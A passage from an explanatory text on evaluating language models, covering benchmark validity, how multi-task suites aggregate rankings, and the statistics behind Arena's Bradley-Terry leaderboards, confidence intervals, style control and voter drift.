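Even if a model has not seen a suite's questions and the answer key is correct, the suite may measure something other than the ability it is named after. The first check is whether its makers define that ability. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed benchmark articles and found that 78.2 percent defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions concerned terms with disputed meanings, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

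The choice of questions can narrow what a test measures even when the skill it targets is clearly defined. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with large numbers.

Testing whether the tasks in a suite share an ability requires statistical analysis of scores from many models. Psychologists look for two patterns. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a mathematics test predicted history scores as well as it predicted other mathematics scores, there would be little reason to say it measured mathematics in particular.

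Kearns looked for these patterns in BIG-Bench Hard, using the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. Two tasks on recalling details from lists, one about penguins and one about coloured objects, correlated at 0.93. The task of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and the task of working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. So the tasks have something in common, but a good score on one can be almost no help in predicting the score on another.

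Kearns then used factor analysis, which tries to explain many scores by a few hidden abilities. For each task, the model is

score = (loading 1 × ability 1) + … + (loading 5 × ability 5) + error

The abilities differ between models and the loadings differ between tasks. A high loading means the task depends heavily on that ability. The error covers anything peculiar to the task, such as confusing instructions. A standard statistical procedure suggested using five abilities. The first accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19.

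Kearns argues that this first factor mostly reflects the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, rather than general intelligence. Size accounted for 47 percent of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns therefore built a second version in which the abilities depend on size. This version also replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing score and levels off at 100 percent. The single dominant factor disappeared, and three factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. The first is most strongly related to counting and simple formulas, and the second to sarcasm, humour and judgements about causes. The third, which appears mainly in the largest models, covers tasks that require keeping track of changes over many steps.

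The role of size is less clear than Kearns suggests. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave nearly the same result, with factors of 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor. The 4,395 models are also less independent than 4,395 people would be. An earlier study of the Leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns removed only those with missing scores.

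Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict performance on a new task. He left out each task in turn, fitted the model to the lowest 80 percent of scores on it and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from one task.

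The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the BIG-Bench Hard average measures a single reasoning ability, but weaker reason to believe that it measures these particular three abilities instead. For someone who needs a model to follow a long sequence of changes, the scores for tracking shuffled objects are more useful than the average, which a model can raise a good deal by getting better at counting.

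Two models can also get the same total by answering different questions correctly. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compares Llama models with models of similar overall ability from three other families. Depending on the family, between 30 and 45 percent of the questions were noticeably easier or harder for the other family than for Llama. An equal total is therefore a poor reason to assume that two models are interchangeable.

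### Tasks as voters

How a suite combines task results can also change the ranking of models. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some suites, such as BIG-bench, average the scores, while others, such as HELM, use only the models' rank on each task.

Suppose model A beats model B on tasks 1 and 2 but loses on task 3. If we rank the models by how many tasks they win, A leads by two to one. If we then add model C, which wins tasks 1 and 2 and comes last on task 3, C has two wins, B has one and A has none, so B is now ahead of A. A's and B's answers have not changed, and A still beats B on two of the three tasks.

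HELM instead counts how often a model beats the others across all tasks, which gives the same order as the average rank. This method is steadier, but adding even weak models can reverse the order of A and B. In the next example, C and D lose to B on every task.

| Models included | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank of A | Average rank of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | A, B | B, A | 1.33 | 1.67 |
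| A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A | 2.00 | 1.67 |

Adding C ties A and B, and adding D as well puts B ahead. C and D both score between B and A on task 3, the only task A loses to B, which makes that loss look worse. Neither scores between them on the tasks A wins.

Zhang and Hardt adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections. It applies to a suite that has at least three tasks and three models, uses only the tasks' rankings of the models, and must handle any rankings the tasks might produce. No rule for combining those rankings can meet three demands at once: X places above Y if every task ranks it higher, no single task always decides the result, and other models don't affect the order of X and Y.

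The theorem does not establish how often the problem occurs. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models in eleven rank-based benchmarks and searched for weaker models whose addition would change their order the most. In more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the ranking. However, seven of the eleven had only 26 models each, so the top fifth was about five models and half the ranking was two places. The search also looked for the worst case, which would rarely arise by accident.

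Arrow's theorem also requires a rule to handle every possible combination of task rankings, but the correlations in BIG-Bench Hard suggest that real tasks tend to agree more than this. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) builds on this kind of limit on disagreement and looks for conditions under which majority decisions between models give consistent rankings.

Averaging the scores solves the problem of added models, since adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. But the ranking then depends on how widely the models' scores vary on each task. Zhang and Hardt replaced part of a task's answer key with random answers, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order. On an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, they could move one of the top 100 models by about 45 places while leaving at least half of every task's key unchanged. The top 100 of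 thousands of models probably had very similar averages, so their exact ranks meant little even before the change.

Across the suites that average scores, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily such changes altered the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.96. A suite that repeated one task a hundred times would have a perfectly stable ranking but measure only one thing. A varied suite is more informative, but its overall ranking depends more on how its makers weight the tasks.

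Developers can exploit the way a benchmark combines task results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a task's data as manipulating that task's vote. Under the rank-based rules it considers, a model that improves on one task through such training never drops in the overall ranking as a result.

An evaluator can check how much a ranking depends on these choices by recalculating it with each task left out in turn, with different weights and, if it is based on task ranks, without the weakest models. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a free software package, measures the disagreement between tasks and the sensitivity of the ranking. If a fixed suite's task scores are published, anyone can run these checks in a few minutes without running any models. If two models change places when one task is dropped, the evaluator should report them as tied.

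## Collecting votes and turning them into a ranking

Every model tested on BIG-bench answers the same questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which catalogues 128,287 released votes, notes that people on the Arena almost never give the same prompt to two different pairs of models. Each vote also compares only two of several hundred models. Producing a single ranking from these votes requires a statistical model of how votes arise, and the ranking depends on that model's assumptions.

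### From prompt to counted vote

A visitor types a request, and the site picks two models and sends it to both. Chiang and colleagues offered no ready-made prompts because they wanted varied requests that resembled real use. The visitor compares the two replies without seeing the models' names, then votes for one reply, "tie" or "both are bad". After each vote the site draws two new models, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Votes from the site's side-by-side mode, where visitors choose the two models themselves, never count.

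Thousands of strangers won't give marks out of ten in the same way. One person's 7 may be another's 9. Asking them which of two replies they prefer avoids this problem.

Arena, the company that runs the site, discards some of the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a classifier that finds prompts meant to expose a model's identity, such as "What is your name?", which account for less than 4 percent of votes. Another filter keeps only a limited number of conversations for the most common 0.5 percent of prompts, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. This second filter slightly changes what the ranking measures, because if thousands of people open with the same greeting, only some of their votes count.

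Since March 2026, Arena has also turned 10 percent of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles have counted toward the ranking since May. The prompts are longer, harder and more often about coding, so the mix of requests behind the ranking has shifted.

### Size and boards

Chiang and colleagues described roughly 240,000 votes in 2024, collected over the site's first nine months, or fewer than three per voter. English accounted for 77 percent of the conversations and Chinese for 5 percent, and no other language reached 2 percent. The average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange, and losing track of long conversations would hardly have lowered a model's ranking. The topics varied widely, though. Software that grouped the prompts by subject found 600 clusters, and the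 largest held only 1 percent of the prompts.

The site is now much larger. On 22 November 2026 the text board listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points, ahead of two other Gemini 4 models with 1520 and 1512. Arena also has separate boards for web development, search, documents and questions about images, and several for generating or editing pictures and video. Sacra's *Free Layer Powers Arena's Commercial Engine* cites Arena's own figures of 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors.

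In June 2026 Arena added a board for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. It doesn't use battles. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records five signals:

- whether the user finally approved or disapproved of the result
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the agent managed to act on corrections
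- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

For each signal, a model's score is its average result minus the average across all models. Arena then averages the five differences, giving recent sessions more weight. Models are assigned at random, so the board is a randomised trial, like a trial of several drugs, and a model can't score well just because it got easier tasks. Arena collected 160,480 tasks in one week.

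The weak point is how Arena defines the signals. Until September 2026, the signal for corrections measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and making more mistakes gave it more chances. Arena has since changed that definition and replaced the one for failed commands, which had a similar flaw.

### The Bradley-Terry model

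The boards that do use battles rank models with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor one strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal strengths give a chance of 50 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every strength changes nothing.

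The Arena publishes strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, a change that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call purely cosmetic. In points, the formula becomes

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. To go the other way, from results to points, take the logarithm of the odds:

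gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so A is rated 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, above B. If B also beats C in 60 of 100 battles, B is about 70 points above C. A is then about 140 points above C, which gives A odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and a 69 percent chance of beating C. This prediction doesn't require any battles between A and C, so the rating model can rank hundreds of language models without many battles for every pair.

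With more models, one set of scores rarely fits all the results exactly, so the Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood. A computer tries out sets of scores for all the models at once, calculates how probable each set makes the votes that people cast, and keeps the set that makes them most probable. For A and B alone, a gap of 70 points makes 60 wins in 100 about 7 times as probable as a gap of zero does, and about 11 times as probable as a gap of 150 does. If every vote has equal weight, each model's predicted number of wins under the best set of scores equals its actual number.

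A tie doesn't fit a formula with only two outcomes. Chiang and colleagues let a result take any value between 0 and 1, so a tie can count as half a win for each model. Anyone who reuses released votes should check how they are coded, because Stanford AIMS Lab's version records a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Fitting the formula to those values would credit one model with a win even though the voter rejected both.

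The formula can also include influences other than strength. In battles that started as direct chats, Arena found that voters favoured the reply on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the conversation. It added a term for each effect and estimates these terms together with the strengths to account for the bias. Style control, the adjustment for length and formatting, works the same way.

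### What a cycle does to the scores

Giving each model a single strength only makes sense if preferences are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. The next table keeps the two results from the example, where A beat B in 60 of 100 battles and B beat C in 60 of 100, and adds 100 battles between A and C. The scores are centred on 1000.

| A's wins over C | A's score | B's score | C's score | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: A beats C |
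|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 1070 | 1000 | 930 | 60% | 69% |
| 50 | 1023 | 1000 | 977 | 53% | 57% |
| 40 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 50% | 50% |

The first row fits the rating formula's assumptions, and the scores describe all three results well. In the last row the preferences form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each model wins 100 of its 200 battles, so all three get the same score, and the formula predicts an even contest for every pair, which is wrong by 10 percentage points each time. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the error comes from the formula.

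Cycles can arise even if every voter is consistent. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The groups might be people who want code, people who want stories and people who want facts. Chiang and colleagues describe a variant of the method that stays statistically valid without transitivity, but a list that gives each model a single score cannot show a cycle.

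The middle row shows a milder but probably more common problem. Adding C to the leaderboard cuts A's lead over B from 70 points to 23, even though voters' preferences between A and B haven't changed. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a link between Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks candidates by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the other candidates. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are included, much as its average rank on HELM does.

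### Reading a gap as a win rate

Scores are easiest to judge when the gap between two models is converted back into one model's chance of beating the other, with a tie counted as half a win.

| Gap in points | Chance that the higher model wins |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, lists the Arena's scores for the first week of September 2026. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, led the text board with 1507 points. Kimi K3 Max, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was twelfth with 1489. The 18-point gap means Claude Fable 5 should win about 52.6 percent of their battles. Someone who used both for a day probably wouldn't notice which was ahead, and could reasonably choose by price.

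Gaps on other boards can be much larger, so first place means much more on some boards than on others. On the web development board in the same week, GPT-6 Astra had 1797 points and Claude Opus 5, in third place, had 1688, which implies that GPT-6 Astra would beat Claude Opus 5 about 65 percent of the time.

Scores from different boards are not comparable, because each board has its own voters and its scores are fitted separately. Even with the same models, the zero point is arbitrary. In the worked example for *Arena-Rank*, the free software that calculates LMArena's leaderboards, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in a set of released votes with a score of 1124. The top fifteen models on the current text board all score above 1490, but that scale has a different starting point.

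### Reweighting pairs that meet more often

Some pairs of models are compared far more often than others. New models start with no votes, and retired ones can't collect any more. Preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the scores are a compromise between conflicting results, and pairs with more battles have more influence on them. If preferences did follow the formula exactly, the uneven number of battles would only make some scores less certain.

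In the middle row of the cycle table, A and C were level after 100 battles. If the site had shown that pair 1,000 times and each had won 500, A's lead over C would fall from 47 points to about 7, just because the site had shown the pair more often. Dividing each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair corrects this. Each A–C vote then counts for a tenth as much as a vote on any other pair, and the lead returns to 47.

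Chiang and colleagues included this reweighting in their 2024 method, and Arena introduced an improved version in July 2025. The weights make the scores less precise, because a few votes on a rare pair can have a large influence. As a result, Arena's intervals widened and more models tied.

Reweighting can't make up for missing data. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a comparison of rating systems in which Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, it could overrate a new model. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven. As a safeguard, Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

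### Confidence intervals and ranks

A confidence interval gives the range of scores that is compatible with the votes, allowing for chance. If one model wins 60 of 100 battles against another, the 95 percent interval for the gap between their scores runs from almost nothing to 140 points, or about 70 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 5 points either side would take about 19,000 battles.

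The formula also gives a useful rule of thumb. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents with well-established scores, the 95 percent interval is roughly

± 680 / √(number of votes)

For Kimi K3 Max, which had 18,090 votes in September, the rule gives an interval of 5 points, the same as the published figure. For Claude Fable 5.1, which had 2,906 votes, it gives 13 points, compared with a published 11. The rule's intervals are too narrow for models with very many votes. For Claude Opus 4.6 in its high-effort setting, which had 72,099 votes, it gives 2.5 points, compared with a published 4. The reweighting may explain part of the difference.

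With the minimum of 1,000 votes, the interval would be about 21 points either way. Only 34 points separated first and fifteenth place on the text board in November, so a model that has just qualified could belong almost anywhere among the leaders. The uncertainty is greater on small boards. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) shows one board from December 2025 with only 51,497 votes for 176 models. The leader had 377 votes and an interval of 33 points either way, and its true rank could have been anything from 1st to 23rd.

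Until July 2025, Arena calculated intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores to see how much they vary. It now uses an equation that gives very similar intervals with far less computation. Chiang and colleagues had tested an equation of this kind, the "sandwich" estimate, which remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, in the sense that the interval covers the best-fitting score. With enough votes in the cycle example, the intervals for all three models would become very narrow around 1000, but every predicted win rate would still be wrong.

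The intervals also account only for random error. They would be just as narrow if every voter shared the same bias, or if a developer had privately tested twenty versions of a model and published only the one with the highest score.

The site turns these intervals into ranks. In the 2024 method, a model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place. Arena now gives each model a unique rank based only on its score, along with a rank spread. The best rank in the spread follows the 2024 rule. The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

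Claude Fable 5.1 was third in September with 1504 points and an interval of 1493 to 1515. No other model's interval lay entirely above 1515, so its best rank was 1. The other models in the top ten all had upper limits above 1493, as did Kimi K3 Max in twelfth place, with 1494, so Fable 5.1's worst rank was about 11. The intervals for Claude Fable 5 (1502 to 1512) and Kimi K3 Max (1484 to 1494) don't overlap, so the difference between those two models is probably real, though small.

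If each of 427 models has a 95 percent confidence interval, about 21 of those intervals will miss the model's true score by chance. A statement about the whole ranking therefore needs wider intervals than a statement about one model, and Chiang and colleagues calculated both kinds. The narrower intervals are enough for comparing two models chosen in advance.

Arena can also publish a score before enough people have voted. It trains a reward model, a program that scores replies as past voters would have, and uses it to compare a new model's replies with those from real battles. Arena tested this on models released after April 2026, using a reward model trained on earlier votes, and the resulting scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from live voting. The reward model picked the better of two models more than 90 percent of the time when they were over 10 points apart. Within 5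 points, neither the reward model nor live voting can separate two models. Arena labels these early scores "AutoEval" and updates them when votes arrive. This is sensible, since a program trained on past votes could easily misjudge a model whose style is new to voters.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Votes are limited, so it matters which battles the site spends them on. Chiang and colleagues made the chance of drawing a pair proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about it. If a pair has *n* battles and *s* measures how much its votes vary, that reduction is

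*s* / √*n* − *s* / √(*n* + 1)

The reduction is large for pairs with few battles and for pairs with near-even results. A pair with 100 battles is about eight times as likely to be chosen as an equally variable pair with 400.

They compared this rule with random selection in a simulation based on 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win rates of individual pairs to a given precision, random selection needed 6,800 votes and their rule 4,400. For the overall scores, the numbers were 17,200 and 16,400. The rule therefore helps a lot when comparing two particular models but very little with the leaderboard, probably because every battle provides information about a model's score, whoever the opponent is.

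Arena now uses a simpler policy, in which publicly available models typically have equal chances of selection, with extra battles for new and leading models. Someone running a private evaluation could do the same and lose little, unless they are deciding between two finalists, in which case most battles should be between those two.

### The difference from Elo

The site's first leaderboards used the Elo system from chess, and people still often call Arena scores Elo ratings. Elo uses the same formula for the chance of winning but updates the scores after every game:

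new score = old score + K × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the rating changes. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, K is 32, and each beats the other once. A wins first and rises to 1016, while B drops to 984. When B then wins, it gains slightly more than A did because it was rated lower, so B ends at about 1001 and A at 999. If B had won first, A would finish ahead. The Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and gives A and B equal ratings.

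Elo counts recent games more heavily, which suits chess because players improve and decline. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this lets a score adapt when conditions change but prevents it from settling on a final value. University of Michigan Engineering points out that Elo results also depend on settings such as K. A fixed version of a language model doesn't improve with practice, so the order of its battles should not matter. The Arena switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023.

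Arena has to assume that each model's strength stays the same, so that a vote from two years ago is as informative as one from last week. But the prompts and voters change even if the model doesn't. Arena, describing its reward model, calls human preferences "a moving target". If voters now care more about brevity than they did in 2024, the score of a model that collected most of its votes in 2024 partly reflects the older preferences. Arena can reduce this effect by discarding old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from that month onwards.

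### Linking all the models

The fit also needs a chain of battles connecting every pair of models. If A and B have met only each other, and C and D have met only each other, the votes contain no information about how A compares with C. Adding 500 points to the scores of both C and D would fit the results equally well. A model that has won all its battles causes a related problem, because raising its score always makes its record more probable, so the best-fitting score is infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues deal with both problems by adding a penalty for extreme scores, which produces a single answer. That answer depends partly on the penalty, so someone with only a few hundred votes should first check that the models are connected and that each has both won and lost.

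Comparing two models through other models is also less precise than comparing them directly. In the first example, where A and C had never met, the predicted gap of 141 points has an interval of about 98 points either way, compared with 70 for each of the two gaps it combines. The text board relies heavily on such indirect comparisons. LLaMA 13B, released in 2023, was 426th in November 2026 and has almost certainly never faced Gemini 4 Carbon. The gap between them is estimated from battles among the models released in the years between.

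## Checking what the votes measure

The confidence interval around a model's Arena score narrows as votes come in, whatever the voters are rewarding. To interpret a high score, we also need to know who votes, what they ask for and which features of a reply win their votes.

### Who votes

Anyone can vote on the Arena, and the site gives voters almost no instructions. Lambert (2024), in *ChatBotArena*, contrasts this with how companies collect human ratings for training models. Companies control who rates, write long guidelines, and should still expect to throw away about a third of the data at first. Lambert thinks the same care would cost too much for a public site.

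*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts 491,867 voters, identified by network address, in the public vote log between May 2023 and August 2024. The most active 1 percent cast 22 percent of the votes it examined, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts has a lot of influence. The log doesn't include voters' ages or occupations, so it can't show whether different groups of people rank the models differently.

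Chiang and colleagues compared voters' choices with experts' on 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, didn't know which model had written which reply. They spent three to five minutes on each battle, looking up facts. Voters agreed with them 73 to 83 percent of the time, and Chiang and colleagues took this as evidence that the votes are of decent quality.

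Those agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponents. Voters preferred it to Llama in 81 percent of battles, and the first expert did in 89 percent. Two people who favoured it that often but otherwise chose at random would agree in 0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11 of the battles, or about 74 percent. The table compares actual agreement with this chance agreement, assuming that every verdict named a winner.

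| Opponent of GPT-4-Turbo | Who is compared | Actual agreement | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

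In the Llama battles, voters agreed with the first expert slightly less often than chance. In the other three comparisons, agreement exceeded chance by 5 to 12 points. The test is therefore good evidence that voters as a group can tell a strong model from a much weaker one, but weak evidence that they pick the better reply in any particular battle.

Voters also gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead than the experts did. Its 81 percent win rate against Llama among voters corresponds to about 254 points, while its 87 and 89 percent among the experts correspond to about 329 and 370. Careless voting would have this effect, because it pulls every win rate towards 50 percent, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order.

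A bias that most voters share could change the order, especially near the top. On the text board, first place leads fifteenth by 34 points, which means a win rate of only 55 percent. Comparing voters with experts won't reveal such a bias if the experts have it too. When the two disagree, the voter isn't always wrong, since the experts were judging replies to other people's questions.

### What they ask

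In the 2024 data, no group of similar prompts held more than about 1 percent of the total, but a popular subject can be spread over many small groups. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 into 400 groups and combined these into broader topics. Programming and AI made up about 30 percent of the total. The resulting ranking may suit programmers, but it depends heavily on requests that other users, such as nurses, are unlikely to make.

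Some prompts hardly test anything. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner 79 percent of the time, though there is little to choose between replies to a greeting. Another 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for language models. These prompts are too few to move the scores much.

The mix of topics matters more, because models are good at different things. When Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately for each topic, the home maintenance ranking had a rank correlation of over 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the figure for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, was 19th overall and first in mathematics. Small topics have noisier rankings, which lowers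 the correlation, so 0.60 probably exaggerates the difference. But MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics, 138 wins and 30 losses, is too lopsided to be luck.

An evaluator can take the released votes, drop those on irrelevant topics and fit the scores again. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people select and weight topics. Using fewer votes makes the ranking less precise. With a tenth of the votes, the confidence intervals are about three times as wide.

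### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024 the group that then ran the site wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) answers this with style control, which adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄))

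As before, *a* and *b* are the models' strengths. The *z* terms compare the two replies in length and in their numbers of lists, headings and bold phrases. Each starts as

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

An extra 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between replies of 20 and 40 tokens, where the result is 0.33, than between replies of 500 and 520, where it is 0.02. The four differences are then put on a common scale.

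The *g* values measure how much each difference sways voters, and the computer estimates them together with the strengths. It can separate the two because the same model writes longer replies in some battles than in others. If the longer reply tends to win whichever model wrote it, *g*₁ is positive, and a model gets less credit for wins that the length of its replies can explain.

Length had by far the largest effect, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold phrases at 0.019. On the chess scale, one unit of extra length had the same effect as 43 points of strength, and one unit of extra lists had the same effect as about 5 points. The adjustment changed the overall ranking as follows.

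| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Long replies usually contain more formatting, so the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the value for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because it now included some of the effect of length.

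Style control can take away credit that a model deserves, because good formatting is part of a good reply. Numbered steps make instructions easier to follow, and a table is often the best way to compare five phones. Length can also come with quality, as when a model sets out the reasoning that leads it to the right answer. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials, which could vary the length of replies while keeping their substance the same.

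There is already some evidence that length helps by itself. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* had an LLM judge rate the accuracy of Arena replies from 0 to 10. Among replies with the same rating and otherwise similar features, one that was longer by a standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) won 60 percent of the time. The extra text may have contained something useful. But in a study by Wu and Aji, who deliberately put errors in the replies, crowd workers preferred long replies with major errors to short correct ones.

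The ordinary ranking is more relevant if customers will read the replies as the model writes them. If a developer will dictate the format or pass the text to another program, the style-controlled ranking gives a better idea of how the models compare apart from style. Arena publishes both rankings for its text, vision, search and document boards.

LMArena later extended the method to tone. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), a Google model sorted replies into five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. But in the full fit, the value for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, so much of the advantage probably came from other differences between the replies.

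One of LMArena's examples shows how easily tone and accuracy get mixed up. A user asks how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. The reply, classed as negative, corrects the user's wording and then answers 7. The right answer is 1, so a voter could reject the reply for its arithmetic without minding its tone.

### Rising standards

The Bradley-Terry fit assumes that a model's strength stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published in November 2026, checks whether voters keep judging the same models in the same way. It uses 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models whose versions never changed, and fits this equation:

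chance of a "both are bad" vote = usual level for that pair + *m* × months since May 2023

Each pair has its own usual level, so a change in which models the site offers can't by itself raise *m*. The estimate for *m* was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), and the average share of such votes was 17.1 percent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that people had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall.

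Adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty only lowered the estimate to 1.63, so harder questions don't fully explain the trend. Votes from the same network address grew harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the arrival of fussier people can't be the only cause either. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived.

Across the whole site, the typical model of August 2024 would have beaten the typical model of May 2023 about 78 percent of the time. Yet voters called both replies bad in 20.6 percent of battles at the end of the period, up from 19.4 percent at the start. This is probably because people expect more as AI improves, though they may also have become better at spotting faults.

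The order of the models held up better. In 2024 the stronger model in a pair won about two thirds of the votes that named a winner, with no trend over the year. This supports the assumption that the models' strengths were fixed that year. In 2023, when votes were few, the stronger model's share fell. The average could also hide changes that cancel out. For example, if voters came to prefer short replies, the stronger model would gain votes in some pairs and lose them in others.

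Rising standards can narrow the gap between two models' scores even if preferences between them don't change. The study's own ratings count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose voters name a winner in 64 percent of battles and the stronger model gets two thirds of those wins. Its win rate is 0.64 × 2/3 + 0.36 × 1/2, or 60.7 percent, which gives it a lead of 75 points. If the share of battles with a named winner falls to 50 percent, a drop about as large as the one in 2024, the stronger model's win rate falls to 58.3 percent and its lead to 58 points. Leaving out the "both are bad" votes would remove most of this effect. For battles that begin as direct chats, Arena keeps only votes that name a winner, so a growing share of these battles would widen the gaps again.

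Anyone who tracks how often users reject a product's replies has a bigger problem, because the rate will rise even if the product stays the same. Keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation makes it possible to correct for this. For each of 18 such models, the study used pairs that didn't include it to estimate the monthly shift. Subtracting that shift reduced the models' average drift from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

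### Users who want different things

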